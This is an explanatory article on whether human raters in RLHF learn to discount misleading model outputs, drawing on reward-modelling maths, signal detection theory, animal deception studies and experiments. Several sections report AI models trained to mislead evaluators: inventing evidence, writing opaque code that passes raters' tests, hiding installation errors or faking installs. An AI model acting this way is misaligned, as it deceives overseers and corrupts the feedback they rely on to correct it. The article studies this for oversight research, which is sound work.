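# Whether human raters learn to discount misleading model outputs over repeated exposure

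## What raters do in RLHF and what learning to discount would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for tasks such as summarizing or giving advice, where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but a person can usually pick the better of two. Raters, also called annotators, labelers or evaluators, make these judgments. Many are paid to judge outputs from one family of models week after week.

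RLHF turns raters' mistakes into training data. If a rater approves an answer that reads well but is false, training strengthens whatever made it persuasive, and the next version of the model may produce more answers like it. How serious this problem becomes depends a good deal on how raters change with experience. They might learn to trust the model less or check its answers more, or they might keep approving persuasive errors at the same rate.

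### From judgments to a trained model

The standard procedure comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 answered more prompts, the reward model scored each answer in place of the contractors, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

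Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two ways to collect ratings. Raters can score a single answer from 1 to 5, or compare two answers on a scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Comparison is more common, and developers often reduce the scale to "A" or "B" before they fit the reward model.

The fitting usually rests on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt, then

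P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is true, so if raters choose a certain kind of wrong answer over a right one 73% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer one point higher.

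In the last stage, the algorithm maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty that grows as the language model's outputs move away from those of the model it started from (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*). The penalty limits how far training can exploit the reward model's errors, but it doesn't correct them.

### Where approval and correctness part

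In a hypothetical case, a rater has three minutes to compare two outputs on whether a long lease lets the tenant leave in the first year without paying a penalty. The first output's answer is yes. It quotes clause 14, which lets the tenant end the lease on sixty days' notice, and explains the clause in two clear sentences. The second output's answer is no, given in one clumsy sentence that mentions clause 22 but doesn't quote it. The rater checks clause 14, finds the quotation accurate, and prefers the first output. But the second output is correct, because clause 22, eight pages later, restricts clause 14 to the second year.

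The rater was somewhat careful here but still rewarded the wrong answer. The reward model now has one more training example that favors confident quotation.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that RLHF can raise approval without raising correctness. It distinguishes three quantities that the lease example combines. The first is the reward developers really want to maximise, such as whether the answer is right, which typically takes experts with no time limit to establish. The second is an individual rater's judgment under time pressure. The third is the automatic stand-in for that judgment, usually a reward model, which inherits the rater's weaknesses.

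The discussion below uses two of their measures. Correctness is how often an output is right by the independent standard, and approval is how often raters accept it as right. The false positive rate combines the two and is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. The lease answer is a false positive.

Comparison labels can hide all this. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair is often just better than the alternative, not correct in an absolute sense. When both answers are wrong, the rater still has to choose one, and the label doesn't show whether the rater believed it.

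### What might change with exposure

The question is whether a rater's false positive rate falls as the rater judges more misleading outputs. A fall would be a sign of discounting, which means giving a source, or some feature of its outputs, less weight after experience with its errors. A developer who looks only at the raters' labels or the trained model can easily mistake something else for discounting.

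Individual raters change with practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), 25 people labelled social influence techniques in 1,021 dialogues. They became more confident in their own competence, and the quality of their labels suggested that some of this confidence was justified. But they were learning a task. Discounting requires a rater to learn about a source, and a rater could get better at the task without doing that.

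The pool of raters changes too. Suppose half of a pool accepts 60% of wrong outputs and the other half accepts 40%, with equal workloads. The pool's false positive rate is 50%. If the more credulous half leaves, the rate drops to 40% even though no individual rater has improved. In real data collection, these effects occur together. *Llama 2* (Meta, 2023) describes 14 weekly batches of preference data, with over a million comparisons in all. Later batches tended to be larger because new annotators kept joining and because annotators worked faster as they grew more familiar with the tasks. Raters also increasingly called two answers nearly equal, which Meta attributed to improvements in the models. A trend across those batches could therefore come from changes in individual raters, in who was hired, or in the models.

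If a rater learns to discount misleading outputs, the reward model won't reflect that change until developers refit it on new labels. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeated training rounds for conversational models in a live product. Its reward models predicted raters' choices in batches collected after their training data only 55–60% of the time for static chats and 50–55% for interactive ones, where guessing would give 50%. They improved on a batch once developers had added it to the training data. The low accuracy may be due more to new kinds of conversation than to any change in the raters, but it shows that a reward model fitted on older labels may capture little of raters' current judgments.

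Many developers therefore repeat the cycle, collecting labels on the newest model's outputs, refitting the reward model and training again. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early Anthropic paper, proposed making this a regular procedure and reported that crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to models trained on a fixed dataset. Such gains don't necessarily show that raters had learned to discount misleading outputs.

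Wolf and colleagues' simulation is a useful check on that reading. They ran four rounds of RLHF in which a large reward model replaced human raters and supplied every label. It applied the same standard each time, so the "rater" could not learn. Even so, fresh labels on the language model's latest outputs were enough to reduce its exploitation of errors in the smaller, refitted reward models. This exploitation tended to shrink from round to round, although the gains diminished after the third.

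Refitting can't remove an error that the raters keep making. If they go on approving the lease answer, each new reward model will reward it too. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best in the simulation, where old labels were as good as new ones. But if human raters had begun to discount misleading outputs, the pooled data would still contain their earlier, more trusting judgments.

### Selective discounting and blanket distrust

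A rater's false positive rate can fall even if their judgment hasn't improved. After the lease case, a rater might start looking for exceptions before accepting a quoted clause. This is selective discounting, which lowers acceptance of wrong outputs in particular. The rater might instead develop blanket distrust and become suspicious of everything the model produces, including right answers.

Signal detection theory distinguishes blanket distrust from selective discounting. In this theory, each output leaves the rater with an impression of how likely it is to be right. Impressions of wrong outputs form one bell curve along a scale, and impressions of correct outputs form another, somewhat higher up. The rater accepts anything above a threshold. Blanket distrust raises that threshold without changing the curves, which move further apart when the rater learns to discount selectively.

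The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is the rater's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate).

A hit is a correct output that the rater accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(90%) is about 1.28.

Suppose a rater accepts 90% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones. Then d′ is 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.03. If the false positive rate falls to 40%, its z-score becomes −0.25. If sensitivity hasn't changed, z for the hit rate has to fall to about 0.77, so the rater accepts only 78% of correct outputs. If the hit rate instead stays at 90%, d′ rises to about 1.53. The last two columns of the table give the share of all outputs that the rater judges correctly, for two mixes of correct and wrong outputs.

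| Rater | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | d′ | Judged rightly, if half are correct | Judged rightly, if 80% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | 65% | 80% |
| After blanket distrust | 78% | 40% | 1.03 | 69% | 74% |
| After selective discounting | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | 75% | 84% |

Both kinds of change reduce false positives by the same amount. But where most outputs are correct, the distrustful rater judges less accurately than before.

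Misinformation researchers have already run into this problem. *Bad News* is a browser game in which players practise spreading false stories so that they'll recognise the tricks later. Early evaluations found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game, which suggested that the game worked. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) report in *Re-examining the bad news game* that two of them reanalysed the existing data with signal detection methods. In all but two cases, players had become more sceptical of headlines generally but no better at telling true from false.

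Research on AI advice shows that a false positive rate alone can make people seem more discerning than they are. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgment, people rejected its advice 80% of the time when it was wrong, but accepted it only 34% of the time when it was right. Together the two averages give a d′ of only about 0.4, because people mostly stuck to their first answer. RLHF raters often have no first answer to stick to, so these figures may not apply to them, but it is still necessary to measure how they respond to both accurate and misleading outputs.

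If a rater comes to distrust a model and marks down both of its answers by the same amount, the distrust has no effect on the comparison label. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts the rater's choice from the difference between the two answers' scores, which stays the same. To change the label, the rater has to mark down one answer more than the other, for instance because it relies on selective quotation. The change helps only if answers with that feature are more likely to be wrong.

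### What an ideal study would measure

Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on a rater's preferences as one of the field's open questions. A study could settle the narrower question of whether raters learn to discount misleading outputs by following the same raters through a long series of outputs whose correctness the researchers already knew, and recording each judgment in order.

A similar record exists for a much simpler task, labeling small photographs. The raw data for CIFAR-10H, a collection of these labels, preserve each annotator's answers in the order the images appeared. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses them to trace accuracy within a session. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but that figure hides changes over the session. Eighteen annotators lost more than 10 percentage points between the first half and the second. One improved over the opening trials,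 stayed near perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The task involved no attempt to persuade the annotators, so the curves can't show how people respond to a source that misleads them.

The series would have to be long. With 50 wrong outputs early on and 50 late, the difference between a rater's two false positive rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so even the fall from 60% to 40% in the example above would be barely distinguishable from chance. Short series can also produce rates of 0% or 100%, for which z has no finite value. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the count of hits or false positives and 1 to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones.

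A study also has to control for the order of its material. Seabrooke and colleagues followed up one of the two studies in which *Bad News* had seemed to sharpen discrimination, because they suspected that the headlines shown after the game had been easier. With 150 participants of Indian nationality, they varied which set of headlines came first and found no significant change in discrimination or general scepticism. A study of raters would likewise have to shuffle its outputs, and use one version of the model or at least record which version produced each answer. It would also need a new question every time. Wen and colleagues showed each evaluator a question only once, because someone who sees it again may judge it better for that reason alone.

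For each rater, the researchers would then plot the share of wrong outputs accepted and the share of correct outputs accepted against the number of misleading outputs already seen. They would also record whether the rater ever found out which answers had been wrong, since in theory learning depends heavily on this feedback. If raters learned to discount selectively, they would accept a smaller share of wrong outputs while their acceptance of correct ones stayed level. If both shares fell and d′ did not change, the raters would have learned only to reject outputs more often.

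## What theory says a rater would need in order to learn

Signalling theory gives a reason to expect raters to become harder to mislead. Biologists and economists use it to study communication between a signaller, who sends a message, and a receiver, who acts on it, when their interests may conflict. A receiver who loses by believing false signals should come to ignore them. In RLHF, the model is the signaller and the rater is the receiver. But the prediction holds only under certain conditions, and a paid rater's job may not meet them.

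### What a receiver gains by ignoring a signal

Suppose a foraging bird hears an alarm call. If it flees, it loses one unit of food. If it stays and a predator is coming, it suffers harm equivalent to losing 100 units. The bird does better to ignore the calls only if fewer than one in a hundred is true, so even a perfectly adapted receiver may respond to many false signals.

Checking an answer takes time, and accepting a wrong one may have no consequences for the rater if nobody traces the mistake. A rater in that position has little to gain from learning how unreliable the model is, because they would still be better off accepting its answers.

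*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what a receiver should believe when a better-informed sender has different interests. The two interact once, and the receiver's action affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. For example, suppose a quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to guess it exactly, the sender wants the guess to be 0.1 too high, and each one's loss is the square of the guess's distance from their preferred guess. The sender can then credibly convey only whether the quantity is above or below 0.3, and the receiver guesses the middle of the reported range. If the sender wants the guess to be 0.25 too high, no message is credible and the receiver always guesses 0.5.

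The sender doesn't mislead this receiver on average, but only because the receiver already knows the sender's bias and strategy. The model doesn't explain how anyone would learn them.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers a receiver who is unsure of the sender's motives and can judge them only by the sender's actions. A sender becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. In some situations, the sender then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

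Suppose a receiver initially thinks a sender is equally likely to be a friend, who always reports truthfully, or an enemy, who reports truthfully 80% of the time. Each accurate report multiplies the odds that the sender is a friend by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so ten accurate reports raise them to about 9 to 1. A single report that the receiver finds to be false reduces them to zero. But if an enemy would save the lie for an important occasion, ten accurate reports on small matters are weak evidence that the sender can be trusted on an important one.

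A language model can produce a similar record without any motive. It might be accurate on questions a rater can easily check and wrong on those the rater can't, so that trust gained on the easy questions carries over to the hard ones. Unlike Sobel's sender, though, the model has no obvious incentive to build up a rater's trust now to exploit it later, because RLHF usually scores each output separately.

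### Vervet monkeys, babblers and drongos

Some animals learn to ignore false alarms. Vervet monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, and look up or run into bushes when they hear an eagle alarm. Cheney and Seyfarth (1996), in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates*, describe playback experiments they had published in 1988. They repeatedly played one monkey's leopard alarm to another when no leopard was near, and the listener soon stopped responding. When they played the same caller's eagle alarm, the listener reacted as strongly as if a monkey had seen an eagle.

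Disbelief did carry over between calls with similar meanings. Vervets use two different-sounding calls, a "wrr" and a "chutter", when they meet a neighbouring group. Listeners that had stopped responding to one monkey's wrrs also responded little to her chutters. Cheney and Seyfarth conclude that vervets compare calls by what they refer to, not just how they sound.

If raters learned in the same way, someone who had caught a model misreading leases might grow suspicious of its answers about other contracts but still trust its medical answers. The rater would be discounting selectively, but would have to learn to do so again for each subject.

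The vervets heard recordings, but live signallers can change their calls when listeners stop believing them. *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) examines fork-tailed drongos in the Kalahari Desert. These birds follow other animals, including pied babblers and meerkats, and give true alarm calls when a predator approaches. But when one of the animals finds a large piece of food, a drongo may give a false alarm and take the food left behind when the animal flees. Babblers would lose out by ignoring drongos altogether, because they watch for predators less and find more food when a drongo is on guard.

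The researchers played 22 babblers sets of three alarm calls, 20 minutes apart. When all three calls were of the same type, the babblers went back to feeding sooner after the third than after the first. When the third call was of a different type, they stayed away from their food for about as long as before. So the babblers had learned to discount the repeated call, but this did not carry over to a different type of call.

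Wild drongos take advantage of this. In 151 repeated attempts to steal from the same target, they changed their call 74% of the time on average, and were more likely to change it after a failed attempt. Changing the call after a failure also led to more successful thefts than repeating it, though this result comes from only 60 attempts and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Each drongo has between 9 and 32 alarm calls. Flower and colleagues note that victims might eventually get used to all of them, or might track an individual drongo's reputation across different calls.

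RLHF could produce the same pattern. If raters begin to reject answers that rely on confident quotation, a reward model refitted on their new labels will score such answers lower. Training will then favor whatever persuasive style raters still approve, and they will have to learn to discount that one too. A language model can vary its style far more than a drongo can vary its calls, so raters are unlikely to learn every style. Tracking the model's record across styles would be a more promising defence, but it tends to make raters distrust everything the model says.

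The monkeys and babblers learned within their own lifetimes, the babblers in under an hour. A population can also become harder to deceive without any individual learning. If some babblers were born less responsive to drongos, and drongos stole so often that these babblers ate better than the others, the less responsive birds would leave more offspring. After many generations the average babbler would be more sceptical, even if each bird trusted drongos equally all its life. Much of the theory of deceptive signals concerns this slower process, in which a deceptive signal benefits the deceiver less as it becomes more common.

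Among raters, the closest counterpart to natural selection is turnover, which can change a pool's average judgment even if no rater's judgment changes. Evidence that natural selection has made a species sceptical is therefore no reason to expect a particular rater to become sceptical over a few months of work. The playback experiments are more relevant, but their listeners could look around and see that there was no leopard, whereas raters often have no such way to find out that an answer was false.

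### How much evidence a rater needs

The following numerical example, which is original and not a published result, illustrates the value of finding out. A rater answers two-option questions with a model's help and wants to know whether the model is right 90% or 50% of the time. At the start, she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. The model is actually right 50% of the time.

Suppose first that the rater gets ground-truth feedback, meaning that someone tells her the correct answer after each question. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds that the model is unreliable by the probability of the result she saw if the model is unreliable, divided by its probability if the model is reliable. A wrong answer multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.1, or 5, and a right answer by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If she starts at even odds, then after three wrong answers and three right ones the odds are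 about 21 to 1 that the model is unreliable.

The natural logarithm of each multiplier measures the evidence in units called nats, which can be added up from one question to the next. Since half the model's answers are wrong, the average evidence per question is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats.

Odds of 20 to 1 require ln(20), or about 3.0 nats, so she needs about six questions. If she had started at 20 to 1 in the model's favor, she would need about twelve.

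Without feedback, she can only compare the model's answers with her own. Suppose she writes down an answer before she sees the model's, and call her own accuracy r and the model's a. The two agree when both are right or, because there are only two options, when both are wrong:

P(agreement) = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

If she is right 70% of the time, she should agree with a reliable model 66% of the time and with an unreliable one 50% of the time. Each agreement or disagreement then provides only about 0.054 nats of evidence on average, so she needs about 55 questions to reach the same odds. The table gives results for other levels of accuracy.

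| Rater's own accuracy | Agreement with a model that is right 90% of the time | Average evidence per question, in nats | Questions needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 60% | 58% | 0.013 | About 230 |
| 70% | 66% | 0.054 | About 55 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.26 | About 11 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.51 | About 6 |

Without feedback, a rater who always knows the answer learns as quickly as she would with it, but one who can only guess learns nothing, because she agrees with the model half the time whether or not the model is reliable. So raters without feedback learn most slowly about the model's reliability on questions they find hard, where they depend on it most.

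The formula also assumes that the rater's mistakes and the model's are independent, so that she is no more likely to be wrong when the model is wrong. That is doubtful for a model trained with RLHF, which can reward errors that raters fail to notice. Suppose the model is right half the time, and she answers correctly on 90% of the questions it gets right but only 50% of those it gets wrong. Her overall accuracy is still 70%. But she and the model are now both right on 45% of questions and both wrong on 25%, so they agree 70% of the time, which is more often than she would expect to agree with a reliable model. If she assumes independence, she will conclude after about 40 questions that the odds are 20 to 1 in favor of the model being reliable.

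Many raters read the model's output before writing down their own answer, and a persuasive output may determine whether they judge it right. If a rater always adopts the model's answer, she agrees with it 100% of the time whether it is reliable or not, so her agreement is no evidence of reliability. If she adopts it on half of the questions and answers independently on the rest, she agrees with the unreliable model 75% of the time and with a reliable one 83% of the time. Even if she knows exactly how easily she is persuaded, she now needs nearly 150 questions to tell the two models apart. If she doesn't know, she will take 75% agreement as a sign that the model is good.

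Ground-truth feedback avoids both problems, because it lets her compare the model's answer with the truth and not with her own opinion.

### Distrust that cancels out

A rater who has learned that a model is unreliable may still not change what the model learns from her labels, because distrusting both outputs equally lowers their scores by the same amount and leaves the comparison unchanged. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a more general result that even unlimited comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant. Scoring outputs one at a time would reveal the constant, but knowing it wouldn't help, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which behavior scores highest.

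Distrust might instead make the rater give less weight to any difference between two outputs, since she believes neither. If she gives a one-point difference half as much weight, her chance of choosing the better-looking output falls from 73% to 62%. Her labels become noisier but still favor the same output.

Discounting a particular feature can reverse the preference. In the lease example, suppose the wrong answer starts with a one-point advantage because it quotes a clause clearly. If the rater has learned to take two points off answers that quote one clause and don't mention exceptions, the chance that she chooses the wrong answer falls from 73% to 27%. But this works only if the other output lacks the feature. If training has given all of a model's outputs the same confident style, a discount for confidence cancels out, just as general distrust does.

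This makes the learning task harder than in the earlier calculation. A rater who learns that the model is right only half the time has reason to distrust all its answers. To change the labels, she needs to learn how often answers with a particular feature are right. If the feature appears in one answer out of ten, and those answers are right half the time when she had expected 90%, she needs about 60 answers with feedback. Without feedback, if her own judgments are 70% accurate, she needs about 550.

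### When part of the model's work is hidden

Lang and colleagues study raters who see only part of what happened, unlike the raters discussed so far, who had all the information they needed. A rater might see an AI agent's final report but not the files it changed. In the formal model, the rater considers every course of events that fits what she observed, assigns each a probability, and values the output at the average of their values, weighted by probability. Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to these averages. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it trains the agent to make events look good to her.

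The resulting error has two parts. Overestimation is the amount by which events look better to the rater than they really are, and underestimation is the amount by which they look worse. Averaged over everything the agent does,

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation.

In the simplest case, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the rater accepts or rejects each answer. Apparent value is then the approval rate, and true value is the share of answers that are right. If half of the answers are right, a rater who accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones has an approval rate of 75%. That is 25 points above the true value, because she wrongly accepts 30% of all answers and wrongly rejects 5%.

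Lang and colleagues prove that when events fully determine what the rater observes, RLHF leads to at least one of two faults, unless the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that is best under RLHF is also truly best, or the truly best policy is also best under RLHF. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better than it would under the truly best policy, and the rater overestimates it more. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the agent less, but the agent does worse work because it spends effort on proving itself. At least one of these faults must occur because RLHF's policy looks at least as good as the truly best one but is worse, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. A larger gap requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

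One of their examples shows how a rater's scepticism can change what training rewards. An agent has to install CUDA, a software package, and the rater reads a log of its work. The agent can hide error messages, so if the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent never tried to install it or the installation failed and the agent hid the failure. If the rater thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. If the rater is suspicious enough, RLHF teaches the agent to install CUDA with the errors visible. A rater who learned to distrust logs that don't mention CUDA could therefore stop this kind of deception.

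Suspicion can also do harm. In another example, the agent has to install NumPy, a programming library, and the normal log records only errors, so an empty log could mean that the installation worked or that the agent skipped it. When a simulated rater put the chance of a successful installation at 90%, standard RLHF taught the agent to skip the work. When the rater put it at 10%, the agent learned to install NumPy but produce a long log that the rater didn't want to read. Neither rater's labels led to the best policy, which was to install NumPy with the normal log. A version of RLHF that took the rater's beliefs into account found that policy in both cases, but developers would have to know those beliefs exactly.

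Lang and colleagues assume that the rater is "stateless", so her beliefs about silent logs never change with experience. They also consider a rater who already knows the agent's policy and how its environment works, and who reasons perfectly from both. Her overestimates and underestimates balance out, so the policy's apparent value equals its true value. She could judge the policy correctly on average without looking at any outputs. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it is the most that learning about a source could achieve. She would also have to relearn the policy each time training changed it.

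A rater who knows how often silent logs hide a failure still can't tell which ones do. Another of their examples proves that sometimes no way of choosing between outputs will help. Suppose an agent can skip the installation, fake it or do it properly. Faked and proper installations look identical, but a proper attempt occasionally fails and leaves the software uninstalled, as if the agent had skipped the job. If raters favor what looks like success, the agent does best by faking, since faking never fails. If they favor what looks like a skipped job, it does best by skipping. Training doesn't reward the proper installation in either case.

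### Conditions for learning

Taken together, the models and the animal studies suggest four conditions under which raters could learn to discount misleading outputs:

1. Raters get ground-truth feedback, or know the subject well enough to do without it. The feedback doesn't have to follow every answer. In the two-option example, a rater who learned the truth about one answer in ten, chosen at random, would need about 60 answers to reach odds of 20 to 1. Experiments on AI advice can test how much difference feedback makes by giving it to some people and not to others.

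2. Mistakes cost the rater something. The cost could be lost pay, a failed quality check or embarrassment, as long as it outweighs the effort of checking. It also has to apply to both kinds of mistake. If an employer penalizes raters only for accepting wrong answers, they can avoid the penalty by rejecting nearly everything.

3. The signaller stays stable for long enough. When developers retrain the model, its accuracy may change and its errors may take a new form, so what a rater has learned about the old version may mislead them about the new one. Weekly retraining would leave little time to learn from a feature that appears in one answer out of ten. Raters could still learn about weaknesses that persist from version to version.

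4. Raters stay long enough to learn and then to use what they've learned. If someone needs 550 answers to recognise a misleading feature and leaves after 600, only the last 50 judgments benefit. A replacement starts from the beginning unless the employer passes the lesson on through instructions or training.

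## Experiments on whether RLHF raises approval without raising correctness

Raters have something to discount only if RLHF makes a model's errors more convincing. Wen and colleagues (posted in 2024, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025) tested this by asking people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF. Approval rose while correctness hardly changed. They called the effect U-Sophistry, for "unintended sophistry", because the training was not meant to reward deception. Other researchers have since traced much of the effect to how the experiment supplied information during training. Two studies of political persuasion give mixed evidence on the effects of training on people's reactions.

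### How the experiment worked

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, the model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem (34 on average).

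Wen and colleagues started with two models of about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They trained both to imitate good answers and then applied RLHF.

The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. A task-specific one was trained to predict people's verdicts, collected in an earlier experiment, on arguments about QuALITY questions. A general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they built an automatic substitute. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. Evaluators' verdicts correlated with this reward (0.59) almost as strongly as with each other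 (0.63), and more strongly than with true correctness (0.49).

Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers as readers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and 20 programmers, mostly students. After everyone had judged ten practice outputs, they dropped people who were careless, cheated or had very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model, leaving 35 readers and 10 programmers. This screening probably lowered the pool's false positive rate before the study began, without any rater learning to judge outputs better.

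Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both rated their confidence that the output was right, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so a rating of 50%, meaning the evaluator was unsure, counted as rejection.

Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers who claimed full confidence in a verdict earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong, while those who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 or $2. Someone who thought a program was 60% likely to be correct could expect $5.80 from claiming certainty and $3.20 from claiming 75%. The scheme therefore rewarded overconfidence, and Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. But evaluators could still expect to earn the most by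 choosing the verdict they thought more likely.

### What changed after RLHF

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the outputs from before and after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 71% |
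| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% | 90% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so their rise can't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

Almost all the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Wen and colleagues don't calculate this, but it follows from their figures if correctness stayed constant. Approved outputs are either right or wrong, and an evaluator's errors are either wrong outputs approved or right outputs rejected. So, as shares of all outputs,

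change in wrong outputs approved = (rise in approval + rise in error rate) / 2

change in right outputs approved = (rise in approval − rise in error rate) / 2.

By this estimate, evaluators approved more wrong outputs after RLHF in every set-up. With the task-specific reward model, their approval of wrong outputs rose by 10.8 points, while their approval of right outputs fell by 4.8. With the general reward model, the two rose by 8.4 and 1.0 points. In programming, approval of wrong outputs rose by about 14 points and approval of right outputs stayed level. Evaluators became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, not just readier to approve, since that would have noticeably raised their approval of right outputs too.

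The 58.5% error rate is higher than the 50% expected from guessing partly because an evaluator who was unsure about a correct answer counted as making an error.

Error rates rose for most evaluators in every set-up, so the results weren't due to a few gullible people. The evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten evaluators and a barely significant rise in error rates (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each reading set-up).

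The evaluators' effort did not drop after RLHF. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after. Programmers approved more errors after RLHF even though they spent slightly longer on the programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

Wen and colleagues also trained models using the known answers, instead of a reward model, to determine the reward. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't make errors much more persuasive when the reward depends only on correctness.

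### How the wrong outputs misled people

After RLHF, the reading model's wrong arguments were more consistent. Before it, the model might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. Both versions invented evidence or quoted the passage selectively, but evaluators found the RLHF version's evidence more relevant and convincing. Its mistakes in causal reasoning were also harder to spot.

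The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs now often passed all of them. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, yet its mistake was easy to find because the code was clear.

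Many programmers looked first for code likely to fail on unusual inputs, such as a reference to an item beyond the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these obvious errors, so a habit that had worked well on earlier outputs became less useful.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) had planned to build on this experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that when they reran the training for the reading task, their models settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. Even before RLHF, the original study's model chose B on 88.5% of questions.

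They found two problems in the code. First, during training, it cut each passage given to the model to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it rated 86–88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the questions. Second, the reward models scored each output without the passage, using only the question, the two answers and the argument.

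The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't detect whether an answer was correct. The score could rise when the argument became more plausible, but generally not when the answer became more accurate.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passages to both the model and the general reward model. To do this, they had to switch from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering instead of after, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They no longer saw reward hacking, which they define as the reward going up while accuracy goes down.

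They also ran a version that kept the new model and instructions but again left out the passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the passages clearly mattered for learning to be correct. But there was no reward hacking in this version either. This conflicts with their claim that missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original set-up, because the new model or instructions had removed it even without the passages.

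Their definition of reward hacking is also stricter than U-Sophistry requires. If the reward rises while accuracy stays near 50%, the model may still be learning to persuade but not to answer correctly. Wen and colleagues' main finding fits this pattern, since approval rose while correctness stayed roughly constant.

Chandna and colleagues retrained models in only one of the three set-ups and ran no new human study, so nobody knows how convincing their improved model's remaining errors were. A model can become more accurate and more useful even as its false positive rate, the share of its wrong answers that people accept, rises. Suppose a model is right half the time and people accept 47% of its wrong answers. If training raises its accuracy to 72% but also raises the false positive rate to 70%, accepted errors fall from about 24% of all answers to 20%.

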